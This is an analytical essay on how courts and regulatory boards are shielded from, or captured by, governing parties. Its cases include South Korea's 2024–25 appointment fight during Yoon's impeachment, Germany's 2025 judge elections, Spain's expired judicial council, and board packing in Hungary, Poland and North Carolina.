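In December 2024 South Korea's Constitutional Court had only six justices, because the terms of the three chosen by the National Assembly had ended and nobody had replaced them. President Yoon Suk Yeol imposed martial law for a few hours on 3 December, and the opposition-controlled Assembly impeached him on 14 December. The court then had to decide whether to remove him from office.

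Removing Yoon required six votes (The Korea Times, 2025), even when seats on the court were empty, so vacancies helped him. The table shows how much they would have helped if each justice had independently had an 80% chance of voting to remove him.

| Justices on the bench | Votes needed to save the president | Chance of removal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 91% |
| 8 | 3 | 80% |
| 6 | 1 | 26% |

The Assembly selected three new justices. Prime Minister Han Duck-soo, then acting president, said he would not appoint them until the ruling and opposition parties agreed. The Assembly impeached him the next day, 27 December, according to I-CONnect's *Constitutional Court Appointments and Acting Presidents in South Korea*. Finance minister Choi Sang-mok succeeded him as acting president and appointed two of the three, which brought the court to eight. He did not appoint the third, Ma Eun-hyuk, whom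 the opposition had recommended, also citing a lack of agreement between the parties.

Both acting presidents were claiming a veto that the constitution does not give even to an elected president. The Assembly's speaker took Choi to the Constitutional Court. While the case was pending, the Assembly voted 168 to 0, with the ruling party absent, for a resolution urging Ma's appointment, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Resolution Urging the Appointment of Ma Eun-hyeok as Constitutional Court Justice*.

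On 27 February 2025 the eight justices ruled unanimously that Choi had infringed the Assembly's right to help form the court. They said neither a president nor an acting president may refuse to appoint someone the Assembly has elected, The Asia Business Daily reported. But the ruling did not itself make Ma a justice, and Choi never appointed him.

The court reinstated Han in late March, although five of the eight justices considered his refusal to appoint the Assembly's choices unlawful, according to scholars quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Scholars' Meeting*. The court concluded that he had not betrayed the public's trust, as JURIST's *South Korea Constitutional Court reinstates impeached prime minister Han as acting president* (2025) reported. An acting president could therefore neglect this duty and keep his job.

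On 4 April the eight justices unanimously removed Yoon from office. Han appointed Ma four days later, too late for Ma to take part in the case. On the same day Han nominated two people for seats that the president fills, due to open on 18 April (Asia News Network's *South Korean acting president fills in judicial vacancies following Yoon ouster*). The Korean Law Professors Association accused him of usurping a power that belonged to the next elected president, according to The Korea Times. Han had earlier refused to complete appointments in which he had no choice, yet he made these two nominations at his own discretion. The court suspended the nominations, and Lee Jae-myung filled the seats after winning the presidential election in June.

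Divided selection stopped Yoon from choosing most of the judges in his own case. Of the eight who removed him, chief justices had selected three, the Assembly two and presidents three. Yoon's predecessor, Moon Jae-in, had chosen at least two of the three presidential picks, so the length of the justices' terms also protected the court. Divided selection also gave the Assembly a right it could defend in court, which US party caps do not give the minority party.

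However, Yoon would have lost even without the Assembly's two new justices, since the other six all voted to remove him. If one of those six had disagreed, the two justices Choi appointed would have decided whether Yoon stayed in office.

The president's formal power to appoint was the weak point, because it let an acting president delay a choice that belonged to the Assembly. A deadline could fix this, for example by having the Assembly's choice take office automatically if the president had not appointed that person within two weeks. The constitution could also let each institution appoint its own justices directly, as the 1960 version would have done.

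### Evidence from other courts

Formal protections are often a poor guide to judges' independence, since a government can write them into a constitution and then ignore them. Melton and Ginsburg (2014), in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter*, found that only the rules for selecting and removing judges improved independence in practice, and that the two worked in combination. The experience of US boards since *Slaughter* fits this finding.

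The effect was strongest in authoritarian regimes and in countries with other checks on the executive. The rules may make less difference in established democracies because courts there are already fairly independent, whatever their constitutions say. The study is only indirect evidence for the Italian and Korean systems, because a country can protect the selection of judges in other ways, such as requiring two branches to agree on each one. Governments that intend to respect their courts may also be more willing to adopt protective rules.

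Tiede's research on Chile and Colombia is a closer test of mixed systems. *Determinants of Legal Invalidation by Constitutional Judges* (2022) found from legislative records that lawmakers in both countries had adopted these systems to balance the branches' voices on the court. *Mixed Judicial Selection and Constitutional Review* (2019) examined individual judges' votes on whether to strike down laws. It concluded that a judge's vote depended more on which institutions had selected that judge and the judge's colleagues than on party ties.

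If the institution that selects a judge matters this much, dividing the selection should produce a more varied court. The influence of colleagues also suggests that judges chosen by different institutions affect one another, much as judges on politically mixed panels do in US appeals courts. But according to Hernández-Huerta, presidents' appointees were more likely to strike down laws in Chile and more likely to uphold them in Colombia. Evidence about presidents' appointees in one country is therefore little help in predicting how they will vote in another.

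These votes also don't measure loyalty directly, because a judge who strikes down a law may be defying the president or helping a president who opposed it. Hernández-Huerta adds that party may have seemed unimportant because ideology is weak in Latin America or because of how Tiede measured it. Spain also has a mixed system, yet judges' votes there tend to follow party lines.

Italy's constitutional court does not publish how each judge voted, so researchers must use its collective rulings. Garoupa and Grembi (2015), in *Judicial review and political partisanship*, studied 972 cases from 1985 to 2005 in which the national government and the regions challenged each other's laws. An early draft, *Judicial Review and Political Bias*, describes their method. For each case, they estimated the share of judges with the same political affiliation as the government that brought the challenge, and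 the share with the same affiliation as the government that made the law. They then tested whether these shares predicted the ruling.

The study covers a period when Italian politics changed but the rules for choosing judges did not. A stable group of five parties governed until a corruption scandal destroyed it in the early 1990s, and from 1996 two rival coalitions alternated in power. Political alignment predicted the court's rulings better in the two-coalition period. A mixed appointment system may therefore produce a more partisan court when parties become more polarized, just as US party-balance rules produced more divided boards.

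The result depends on labeling judges by party, which was difficult for those whose old parties had disappeared. In the early draft, the result also weakened when Garoupa and Grembi added measures of how many judges opposed each side. The draft also shows that judges appointed under the new party system did not become a majority until 1997, three years after the first election under new voting rules.

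### When one party controls several institutions

Giving each institution its own seats does little to protect a court if the same party controls most of the institutions. On a nine-seat court where three institutions fill three seats each, a party that controls two of the institutions will eventually hold six seats. Five are enough for a majority, and in South Korea six are enough to remove a president.

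If there are only two parties and each institution belongs to one of them, one party always controls at least two of the three institutions. That party fills six or all nine seats, provided control does not change before the seats turn over. If each party has an even chance of winning each institution, independently of the others, one party will control all three a quarter of the time. Otherwise the other party gets three seats, so its judges can argue with the majority but not outvote it. Dividing appointments among partisan institutions can therefore stop a party from taking every seat, but not from winning a majority.

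An institution outside party control can keep one party from appointing a majority of the court, but only if rival parties control the other two appointing institutions. For example, the president, parliament and senior judges might each fill three of nine seats, with the judges choosing without regard to party. Each party then fills three seats if different parties control the presidency and parliament, but a party that controls both fills six.

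Italy's three-fifths rule for parliament's appointments makes it harder for a governing coalition to capture the court. A coalition whose ally was president might get all five of the president's seats, but it would normally have to share parliament's five. Three of those would give it eight of the fifteen seats, a bare majority, while two would leave it with seven and in need of support from a judge chosen by someone else.

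Staggered terms can also slow a party's capture of a court. Suppose one of the nine seats opens each year and the three institutions take turns filling them. A party with no allies on the court wins control of the first two institutions. It fills seats in years one, two, four, five and seven, so it needs seven years to get a majority and must keep control of both institutions throughout. If each institution's three seats open together, as the Assembly's did in South Korea, the party needs only two rounds of appointments.

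One appointing institution may also help choose another. In South Korea, the president appoints the chief justice with the Assembly's consent, and the chief justice selects the remaining three constitutional justices. A party that holds both the presidency and the Assembly can therefore influence who makes those three selections. Lee's party already had a majority in the Assembly when he became president in 2025. The earlier crisis over Yoon tested the system while rival parties controlled the presidency and the Assembly, the conditions under which it should work best.

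South Korea's earlier constitutional committee had the same nine seats and the same three sources of members, but the 1972 constitution also let the president in effect appoint a third of the Assembly. The committee made no decisions from 1972 until the end of 1987, partly because of appointments and partly because the Supreme Court could refuse to pass cases on to it.

Georgia shows that one party can capture a constitutional court despite divided appointments, even in a country with competitive elections. The president, parliament and the Supreme Court each choose three of the court's nine judges, and parliament needs only a simple majority. The ruling party, Georgian Dream, gained control of the council that nominates Supreme Court judges. With influence over the Supreme Court and a cooperative president, it could fill the whole constitutional court with its allies. Governments in Hungary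 and Poland changed or broke the rules to take over their constitutional courts, but Georgian Dream could do so while leaving the three-way division in place.

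## Do supermajority appointment rules produce agreement or blockage?

Georgian Dream could fill parliament's seats on Georgia's constitutional court without opposition votes because it needed only a simple majority. Many countries require a supermajority, a share of the vote set higher than a simple majority, so that the governing parties need some opposition support. A group can block a candidate with more than a third of the votes under a two-thirds rule, or more than two fifths under a three-fifths rule.

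When no party has enough votes to appoint members alone, the parties can agree on a candidate both sides accept, trade seats so that each side chooses some members, or leave the seats empty. Trading is easier when several seats open together, because a single seat can go to only one side. It also doesn't require moderate candidates, since each party can vote for the other's partisans in return for votes for its own.

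The threshold also affects which opposition party the government must deal with. Suppose a government has 52 of 100 votes and two opposition parties have 35 and 13. Under a three-fifths rule, the government needs eight more votes and can get them from either party. Under a two-thirds rule, it needs fifteen more, and the larger opposition party has a veto because only it can supply them.

A supermajority rule does not force compromise if one coalition already has enough seats to meet it. In 2016 Albania's government had slightly more than 60% of the seats in parliament. The opposition feared that a three-fifths rule would let the government choose all the non-judges on a new judicial council, so it asked for two thirds instead. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, considered both thresholds legitimate. Its *Draft Final Opinion on the Revised Draft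 Constitutional Amendments on the Judiciary* (2016) cites Hungary as a country where even two thirds had not been enough to make the government compromise.

### Germany's missing votes

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has sixteen judges, who serve single twelve-year terms. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, and the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, each elect half of them by a two-thirds majority. The main parties have long shared out the nominations. The conservative CDU and the center-left SPD take turns choosing the court's president, according to *Il Bundestag elegge tre nuovi giudici costituzionali* (2025), a research note from Italy's Constitutional Court.

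The federal election of February 2025 made this arrangement harder to sustain.

| Party | Seats in the Bundestag |
|---|---|
| CDU/CSU (conservative, in government) | 208 |
| AfD (far right) | 152 |
| SPD (center-left, in government) | 120 |
| Greens | 85 |
| The Left | 64 |
| SSW (Danish minority party) | 1 |
| Total | 630 |

If every member votes, a candidate needs 420 votes. The two governing parties have 328. With the Greens they have 413, seven short, so a candidate with full support from all three parties would still need votes from the Left or the AfD. Those two parties together can block any candidate, as the law firm Noerr pointed out in *Federal Constitutional Court dismisses summary motions against resolution by 20th Bundestag* (2025).

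In July 2025 the Bundestag was due to fill three seats on the Federal Constitutional Court. Its twelve-member selection committee had approved all the candidates, including Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf, a law professor nominated by the SPD. Many CDU/CSU members refused to support her, mainly because of her views on liberalizing abortion law. Chancellor Friedrich Merz and the CDU/CSU's parliamentary leader, Jens Spahn, tried to persuade them and failed, according to OSW (2025), a Polish research institute. The Bundestag took all three elections off its agenda at short notice.

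The party leaders had agreed on Brosius-Gersdorf but had not secured enough votes to elect her. If all 152 AfD members had voted against her, 59 more votes against her would have blocked her even with everyone else in favor. A supermajority rule can therefore give a veto to a faction within a governing party as well as to the opposition.

Brosius-Gersdorf withdrew on 7 August (Berry, 2025, *German top court nominee Brosius-Gersdorf ends candidacy*). The SPD replaced her with Sigrid Emmenegger, a federal administrative judge and SPD member. On 25 September the Bundestag elected Emmenegger with 446 votes, Ann-Katrin Kaufhold, another SPD nominee, with 440, and Günter Spinner, a labor judge considered close to the CDU, with 424. The official minutes, the Bundestag's *Amtliches Protokoll* (2025), record 613 ballots. Because the threshold is based on votes cast, each nominee needed 409.

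At least 33 of Emmenegger's votes must have come from outside the CDU/CSU, the SPD and the Greens, even if every member of those parties voted for her. The Left had let its members vote as they wished. taz (2025) commented that the party got little in return and that a right to nominate judges remained a distant prospect.

The two-thirds rule let conservatives reject a particular SPD candidate, but the SPD still chose the replacement candidate. The two sides traded seats, and each could veto the other's most contentious choices. They reached agreement fairly quickly, and the judges whose terms had ended stayed on as holdovers. One of them, Josef Christ, served almost ten months past the end of his term.

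### Letting the other chamber choose

Germany had prepared for a longer blockage by amending its constitution in December 2024 so that one chamber could elect a judge if the other failed to. The accompanying bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesverfassungsgerichtsgesetzes und des Untersuchungsausschussgesetzes* (2024), sets out the timetable. The responsible chamber has two months after a vacancy or the end of a term to elect a successor. If it fails, the court suggests candidates, a step expected to take about a month. If the chamber has still elected nobody three months later, either chamber may fill the seat, and the first to elect a judge does so.

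The two-thirds requirement applies in both chambers. A judge elected through the fallback counts as the original chamber's choice, so that chamber fills the seat next time. The court can make suggestions without being asked, so a chamber can't stall the process by doing nothing.

The court had suggested Spinner in May 2025, so under this timetable the Bundesrat could have filled Christ's seat from late August. The Bundestag acted about a month later. There is little sign that the fallback hurried the Bundestag, because the governing parties already had a strong reason to settle a dispute that threatened their coalition.

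A party that can block candidates in the Bundestag but not in the Bundesrat gains nothing by waiting. The governing parties may gain from the delay instead, if they can find a two-thirds majority more easily among the state governments. If the same parties can block candidates in both chambers, the fallback does not fill the seat and the holdover stays in office.

The reform put the number of judges and their terms into the constitution but left the two-thirds rule in ordinary law, which a simple majority can change. A government that cannot get two thirds for its candidates could therefore lower the threshold. Sauer's *Stellungnahme*, written evidence to the Bundestag, recommended putting both the rule and the fallback into the constitution. According to Karpenstein's *Sachverständigen-Stellungnahme* (2024), the German Bar Association wanted at least to require the Bundesrat's consent for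 changes to judicial elections. The argument against entrenching the rule is that a minority blocking appointments could then also block any attempt to change it.

### Spain's expired council

Spain's General Council of the Judiciary appoints the country's senior judges and two members of its Constitutional Court. Its twenty ordinary members serve five-year terms and need a three-fifths majority in parliament to be appointed. Their terms ended in December 2018, but the two main parties did not agree on successors until 25 June 2024. The old members stayed on for more than another full term.

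The conservative People's Party (PP) had a clear reason to wait, because after it lost power in 2018 the council still had the conservative majority acquired under the PP. Nordot's *Spain's socialists and conservatives end dispute over judicial posts* reports that the PP then tried to preserve that majority. The Socialist government could not replace the members without PP votes, so the rule meant to prevent one-party control prolonged the influence of an earlier majority.

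In March 2021 a new law stopped the expired council from appointing senior judges. This made the council less useful to the PP, but nobody else could make the appointments. By June 2024, 26 of the Supreme Court's 79 posts were vacant, according to The Irish Times (2024). The blockage had lasted another three years, and much of the harm fell on the courts and people waiting for judgments.

The European Commission agreed in January 2024 to mediate, and the parties settled after five months of talks. They also faced a deadline, after which Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez had threatened to introduce a law taking the power to appoint senior judges away from the council. The law would have ended the PP's benefit from keeping the old members and allowed the vacancies to be filled another way. The agreement came days before the deadline, but the mediation was under way at the same time, so it is hard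 to tell whether the threat or the mediation mattered more.

The Socialists and the PP each chose ten of the new members. Vicente Guilarte, the council's acting president, called the deal an agreement between "two very politicised political forces". The new council needed at least twelve votes to choose the president of the Supreme Court, so neither group of ten could do it alone, and the parties had moved part of their bargaining from parliament to the council.

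Spain's Constitutional Court had warned in 1986 that dividing the seats by party quota in this way could politicize the council, though it upheld the law letting parliament choose the council's twelve judges. The constitution requires a three-fifths vote in parliament only for the eight lay members and lets legislation decide how to choose the judges. Judges originally elected the twelve themselves. Groppi, in *Setting Standards on Judicial Councils*, explains that the Socialists gave the choice to parliament in 1985, after conservative Supreme Court judges had dominated the first council.

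The 2024 settlement required the new council to propose a different method of choosing its judicial members. The council proposed two options. Under the first, judges would elect the members directly. Under the second, parliament would choose from candidates preselected by judges. In October 2025 the Venice Commission favored the first, with safeguards for candidates outside the judges' associations. It rejected a final political vote on the judicial members, even by a supermajority. Ara (2025) reported that the Spanish government was ignoring this advice.

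### Should the old members stay?

As on US boards, holdovers help whichever side prefers the existing members. In Spain that was the PP. In Germany the effect was smaller because the parties share out nominations. If each party can replace its own former nominees, delay does not give either more seats.

The Venice Commission still recommends that courts have a way to keep working when appointments stall. It advised Montenegro to let constitutional judges stay on after their terms end, according to Human Rights Action's *Venice Commission issues numerous recommendations regarding the Constitutional Court* (2025). Montenegro's first attempt at such a rule was too vague. Human Rights Action (2026) reported that the commission wanted the law to specify how many judges the court needed and what would happen if several terms ended together.

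Italy's constitutional judges must leave when their terms end, so a party cannot keep a friendly judge in office by delaying the replacement, though it can still gain from delay if it likes the views of the remaining judges. One of the court seats that parliament fills fell vacant in November 2023 and stayed empty until February 2025, when parliament filled it together with three others that had opened in December 2024. The four vacancies had left the court with eleven judges, the minimum it needs to operate. The risk of a shutdown gave the parties a reason to settle, and four seats were easier to share than one.

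### Lowering the threshold

Another solution is to require fewer votes in later rounds. The Venice Commission (2022), in a collection of its earlier opinions, warns that the majority may then not try to compromise in the first round, because it can wait for a later round in which its own candidate can win.

Suppose a governing majority values a nine-year term for its own candidate at 100 points and one for a compromise candidate at 60. If the threshold falls to a simple majority after twelve weeks, and the delay shortens the term, the government loses less than 3 points by waiting. The compromise would become the better choice only if the wait lasted more than three and a half years. The opposition loses its influence as soon as the threshold falls, so it has a strong reason to settle early.

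Georgia required a two-thirds majority in parliament to appoint election commission members in the first two rounds of voting, three fifths in the third and a simple majority in the fourth, with at least four weeks between rounds. The Venice Commission called this a step forward in *Urgent Joint Opinion Revised Draft Amendments to the Election Code*, although the ruling party could still appoint members without other parties' support after twelve weeks. The Venice Commission was far more critical of a procedure Georgia later adopted for filling vacancies, which it considered insufficient to ensure a consensus.

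Moldpres reported that the Venice Commission recommended that Moldova leave a real interval between a three-fifths vote and a second vote by simple majority, so that the parties would have time to negotiate. The interval does little, however, to change the majority's incentive to wait for the second vote. Italy's rule is safer because its threshold never falls below three fifths.

A lower threshold is sometimes sensible from the start. The Venice Commission generally prefers two thirds for the lay members of judicial councils, but it accepted three fifths in Moldova because a threshold that parties have no realistic chance of reaching would only cause blockages.

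### Giving the choice to someone else

The Venice Commission argues that a fallback for deadlocked appointments works best when it is "unattractive both to the majority and the minority". In 2020 it suggested that Bulgaria might temporarily let the president or another independent official, such as the ombudsman, choose some members of its judicial councils if parliament could not agree. This gives both sides a reason to compromise only if neither expects the official to favor it, since a government allied with the president would do better to wait for the president to choose.

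Albania's constitution gives parliament 30 days to elect a constitutional judge by a three-fifths majority from the three highest-ranked candidates. If parliament fails, the top-ranked candidate gets the seat. The side that prefers that candidate can let the 30 days run out, so the parties have a reason to agree on someone else only when both dislike the top-ranked candidate.

A lottery makes the ranking harder to manipulate. Each year Albania's president draws the nine members of the ranking body by lot from eligible judges and prosecutors. Neither party can be sure in advance who will rank the candidates, but both know the result before they decide whether to wait.

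The ranking body selected by lottery for 2017 never met because some members resigned and others failed an anti-corruption review, according to the Venice Commission's *Draft Opinion on the Appointment of Judges to the Constitutional Court* (2020). The anti-corruption review also left the High Court with too few judges to fill its three seats on the Constitutional Court.

Countries could also use a lottery to choose the appointee when the parties can't agree. Suppose each side values its own candidate at 100, its rival's at 0 and a compromise at 60. A lottery between the two partisan candidates is worth 50 on average to each side, so both should prefer the compromise. But if two of the three names in the lottery favor the government, it is worth about 67 to the government, which will wait for the lottery rather than compromise. The method therefore depends on a balanced list, and the parties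 may fight over the list instead of the appointment.

### Avoiding the need for a fallback

A parliament can also give the opposition some seats without giving it a veto. For Albania's judicial council, the Venice Commission suggested giving each member of parliament one vote to fill five seats. The five candidates with the most votes would win, so no blockage could occur. A party with more than a third of the votes could guarantee itself two seats by dividing its votes evenly between two candidates.

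Under this system, neither side gains by waiting, but they do not have to choose moderates. The opposition's members could object, as minority members can on US boards, but they could not stop the government from filling the other three seats with loyalists.

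## How do governments get around rules on who sits on a board?

A government with enough votes to change a board's rules can often take control of the board without firing anyone or leaving a seat empty. Board packing means adding seats, or otherwise changing a board's legal structure, to change who controls it. The table gives one example of each main method.

| What changes | Case | Effect on control |
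|---|---|---|
| Number of seats | Hungary enlarged its Constitutional Court from 11 to 15 in 2011 | The governing party filled the new seats alone |
| Length of terms | Hungary gave its new Media Council nine-year terms in 2010 | Members could outlast two elections |
| Retirement age | Hungary set a limit of 70 for constitutional judges in July 2026, by 139 votes to 6 | Four of 15 judges had to leave |
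| Appointing body | North Carolina moved elections board appointments from the governor to the auditor in December 2024; the House overrode a veto by 72 to 46 | A 3–2 Democratic board became a 3–2 Republican one |
| Voting threshold | Poland required two-thirds majorities and 13 judges for most Constitutional Tribunal rulings in December 2015, by 235 votes to 181 | The Tribunal could not comply without seating judges it considered unlawfully elected |
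| The board's existence | Hungary replaced its broadcasting commission with the Media Council in 2010 | One party's nominees took every seat |

Adding seats works best for a government that already has allies on the board. If it has *a* allies among *n* members, it must add more than *n* − 2*a* seats and fill them all with allies to gain a majority. On a court of 11, a government with four allies needs four new seats, but one with two allies needs eight. Eight new seats would be hard to present as ordinary reform, so a government that starts with few allies has reason to combine adding seats with other methods.

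### Hungary from 2010

In 2010, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats in Hungary's single-chamber parliament. Those seats were enough to amend the constitution without votes from any other party.

In Hungary, constitutional judges needed a two-thirds vote in parliament. They also had to be nominated by a committee in which every parliamentary party had equal representation, so the parties usually had to compromise, as Népszava's *Alkotmánybíróság* (2026) explains. In July 2010 Fidesz changed the committee to reflect the parties' shares of seats, and then controlled both nomination and election. The two-thirds rule remained but no longer gave the opposition any influence.

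Fidesz then enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15. In April 2011 parliament adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, by 262 votes to 44. It lengthened judges' terms from nine years to twelve. By spring 2013 judges elected under the new nomination rule were a majority. But in 2016 LMP, a small green opposition party, supported the election of four judges who are still on the court.

The government also changed judges' retirement ages. According to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026), Fidesz lowered the age to 62 in 2011 to force out senior judges. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled this unlawful in 2012. The next year, Fidesz lifted the age limit for constitutional judges so that five it favored could stay.

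The media regulator changed more abruptly. Each party in parliament had nominated members of the old broadcasting commission, which Fidesz abolished in 2010. Fidesz replaced it with a five-member Media Council, elected by a two-thirds vote, and filled all five seats with its own nominees. Their nine-year terms were not staggered, so the four ordinary seats came open together, and Fidesz filled them all again in 2019. Staggering would have made little difference while Fidesz kept its two-thirds majority, but it would have given a later parliament some seats to fill sooner.

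### Poland in 2015 and 2016

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal has fifteen judges, whom the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, elects by an ordinary majority for single nine-year terms. In October 2015, shortly before an election, the governing Civic Platform and its allies elected five new judges. Three of the seats would fall vacant before the new Sejm met, but the other two would not open until December and were therefore for the new Sejm to fill.

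The Law and Justice party (PiS) won the parliamentary election. President Andrzej Duda, who came from PiS, refused to swear in any of the five judges elected in October, and the new Sejm declared their elections void and chose five judges of its own. On 3 December the Tribunal ruled that the October elections were valid for three seats and invalid for two, so PiS was entitled to fill only two of the five seats it had claimed.

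Later that month the Sejm required at least thirteen judges for most cases. In January 2016 the Tribunal's president admitted the two PiS judges whose seats were not in dispute, which brought the number of working judges to twelve. The Tribunal could reach thirteen only by admitting a judge it considered unlawfully elected. In March it struck the law down with twelve judges anyway, and the government refused to publish the ruling. The standoff ended in December, when the president's term expired and his successor, one of the PiS judges, admitted the three whose seats were disputed. In *Xero Flor v. Poland* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that a panel that included one of those three was not a lawfully established tribunal.

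PiS took a different approach to public broadcasting because the constitution protects the National Broadcasting Council, and PiS did not have the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution. In 2016 it left that council in place and created another, the National Media Council, with power to appoint and dismiss the heads of public television and radio. The Sejm elects three of the new council's five members, and the president appoints two from candidates proposed by the opposition. All serve six-year terms. PiS could therefore outvote the opposition three to two. In December 2016 the Tribunal ruled that the law could not shut the older council out of these appointments, but Parliament did not change the arrangement.

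### North Carolina's elections board

The governor appointed all five members of North Carolina's State Board of Elections. No more than three could belong to one party, so the governor's party normally had a majority. Roy Cooper, a Democrat, won the governorship in November 2016. Before he took office, the Republican legislature passed the first of six laws on the board's structure.

| Law | Members | Who chose them | What happened |
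|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 8, divided equally between the parties | Governor and legislative leaders, four each | Trial court struck it down in March 2017 |
| April 2017 | 8, divided equally | Governor, from party lists | State Supreme Court struck it down in January 2018 |
| Early 2018 | 9, including one from neither party | Governor, from lists | Trial court struck it down in October 2018 |
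| December 2018 | 5, at most three from one party | Governor | Governed appointments until 2025 |
| October 2023 | 8 | Legislative leaders | Trial court blocked it before it took effect |
| December 2024 | 5, at most three from one party | State auditor | Took effect in May 2025 |

An even split would have taken control from the governor's party and made deadlocks likely, as at the Federal Election Commission, though it sounds fairer than a three-to-two majority. In *Cooper v. Berger* (2018), the North Carolina Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that the 2017 law left the governor too little control over the board to ensure that it carried out the laws faithfully. The justices divided by party, with the Democrats in the majority.

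The legislature also proposed a constitutional amendment to establish an eight-member board whose members it would choose. This would have ended most of the litigation, because a state court cannot easily strike down part of its own state's constitution. About 62% of voters rejected the amendment in November 2018.

The law that succeeded changed much less. It kept the five seats and the party cap but moved the appointments to the state auditor, who is also elected. Lawmakers could argue that the power had stayed within the executive branch. A Republican, Dave Boliek, had just been elected auditor, while another Democrat, Josh Stein, had won the governorship. Republicans put the change in a bill presented as hurricane relief and overrode Cooper's veto in December 2024, weeks before they lost their veto-proof House majority by one seat.

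A trial court ruled against the transfer in April 2025 by two votes to one, but the Court of Appeals let it take effect. Boliek appointed three Republicans and two Democrats on 1 May, and the new board soon replaced the state's elections director. Later that month the state Supreme Court, where Republicans now had a five-to-two majority, declined to intervene while the case continued. The auditor also gained the governor's power to choose the chair of each county's elections board, so control changed in all 100 counties.

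### How hard is the rule to change?

A rule about who sits on a board offers little protection if the government can easily change it. An ordinary majority can repeal the rule if it is set by ordinary law. If the rule is in the constitution, the protection depends on how often one party can reach the threshold for an amendment.

In Hungary the threshold was two thirds of a single chamber, under an electoral system that greatly favors the largest party. Sadurski (2026), in *Special Feature*, notes that Fidesz won 67.8% of seats with 54% of the vote in 2022. In April 2026 Péter Magyar's new party, Tisza, won 70% of seats with the same share of the vote. Both times, one party could act alone under a two-thirds rule written to require agreement between parties. Tisza now wants to make a constitutional majority harder to win, according to Teraz.sk's *Maďarská Tisza chce sťažiť získanie ústavnej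 väčšiny v parlamente* (2026). That could protect Hungarian boards more than another rule about who sits on them.

The voting threshold must also apply to changes to the threshold itself. Since 1995, Hungary's old constitution had required a four-fifths vote to set the procedure for writing a new one. But a two-thirds vote could amend that clause, and in 2010 Fidesz used its two-thirds majority to delete it.

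Governments can get around even a well-protected rule if no one enforces it. PiS never had the votes to amend Poland's constitution, but it took over the Constitutional Tribunal by refusing to swear in judges and ignoring rulings. North Carolina's voters rejected a change to their constitution, but the legislature later passed a statute taking control of the elections board away from the governor, at a time when the state Supreme Court was friendlier to it. Difficult amendment procedures protect boards best in countries where governments obey courts they dislike.

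### When the protected board is already captured

Long terms, staggering and high thresholds protect whoever holds the seats, so if one party captures a board first, these rules protect its appointees from the next government. A Hungarian constitutional judge elected in early 2026 for twelve years could have served until 2038, through three more parliaments.

When Donald Tusk's coalition replaced the Law and Justice party (PiS) in Poland's government in December 2023, PiS had chosen all fifteen judges of the Constitutional Tribunal. The coalition had 248 of the Sejm's 460 seats. With every member voting, it needed 276 votes to override a presidential veto and 307 to amend the constitution. In 2024 President Andrzej Duda sent the coalition's bills to reform the Tribunal to the Tribunal itself instead of signing them. His successor, Karol Nawrocki, won the presidency in 2025 with PiS support,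 so the coalition still could not count on a signature.

The coalition moved faster on public broadcasting, where the National Media Council's terms ran until 2028. In December 2023 the culture minister bypassed the council and dismissed the broadcasters' management under company law. He put the companies into liquidation after Duda vetoed their funding. The coalition could cite the Tribunal's 2016 ruling against the council's powers, but even some critics of PiS doubted that company law allowed the dismissals.

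In Hungary, Tisza had the votes that Tusk lacked. Magyar gave Fidesz-era office holders until the end of May 2026 to resign, but none did (Népszava, *Fékek, ellensúlyok és hármas alá*, 2026). In June parliament passed a media law by 145 votes to 39 (Teraz.sk, *V Maďarsku sa skončilo doterajšie vedenie verejnoprávnych médií*, 2026). The law ended the terms of the Media Council's president and members the day after it was published (Gondola, *Megszűnik a közmédia vezetőinek megbízatása*, 2026). On 13 July parliament passed the 17th Amendment to the Fundamental Law by 139 votes to 6, while Fidesz boycotted the session (ABC News, *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president*, 2026).

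The amendment removed President Tamás Sulyok and ended the terms of five of the fifteen constitutional judges. Four, including the court's president, Péter Polt, had to leave on 1 September because they were over 70. The fifth, Csaba Hende, lost his seat because the amendment barred anyone who had spent twelve years in parliament from standing again, and constitutional judges must be eligible to stand. Domány (2026) points out in *Nem csak négyen kényszerülnek távozni az Alkotmánybíróságból* that the age limit will also cut short other judges' terms as they turn 70.

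Tisza still did not gain a majority on the court, as its picks make up six of the fifteen judges. It chose Hende's successor and in September nominated five more, one of them for a seat that opened normally in November. Long terms slowed even a government that could rewrite the constitution, because it chose to remove only some of the judges.

The amendment also removed some powers instead of replacing the people who held them. The Budget Council, where Fidesz appointees sat, could veto the state budget, and the president could dissolve parliament if no budget passed by the end of March. Gizińska (2026), in *Amending Hungary’s Constitution to dismantle Fidesz’s grip on power*, explains that the amendment abolished the veto to prevent such a dissolution. It also reduced the range of laws that need a two-thirds vote. A later government with an ordinary majority will therefore depend less on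 the opposition, but its laws will also be easier to reverse.

### Should a reforming government override the terms?

The main argument for overriding fixed terms is that they exist to protect a board's independence, which a party that filled every seat alone has already destroyed. Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026), in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, accept that exceptional removals may be justified where office holders helped to erode the rule of law. All three work for the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group that often criticized Orbán. They want any removal to be clearly justified and proportionate, to follow broad consultation, and to come with an independent way of choosing successors.

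Waiting also has drawbacks, especially when the captured board can block reform. IACL-AIDC Blog's *Constitutional Reconstruction and Removal of Veto Players* notes that constitutional courts can annul laws and perhaps even constitutional amendments. It finds a stronger case for removing a president where reformers lack the votes to override vetoes, as in Poland. Those reformers will usually lack the votes to remove the president too. In Hungary, Tisza had the power to remove the president but less need to, because his role was mostly ceremonial.

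Critics answer that a fixed term offers little protection if each new majority can declare its predecessor's appointees illegitimate. Gizińska warns that any future government with a constitutional majority could use the precedent. In October, Fidesz gave a Venice Commission delegation a document arguing that the early removal of the president and five judges raised serious questions about institutional independence (Ancsy (2026), in *A Fidesz-frakció a Velencei Bizottság delegációjával találkozott Budapesten*). The argument's merit does not depend on Fidesz, whose own record makes it a less credible critic.

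Human Rights Watch objected mainly to the procedure. The government gave the public five days to comment, and it removed Sulyok by amending the constitution when it could have impeached him. The short comment period is hard to defend, since a few more weeks would have done little harm. The objection about impeachment is weaker, because the Constitutional Court would have conducted it, and judges chosen under Fidesz controlled the court. Ordinary ways of holding officials accountable may not work when they depend on another captured body.

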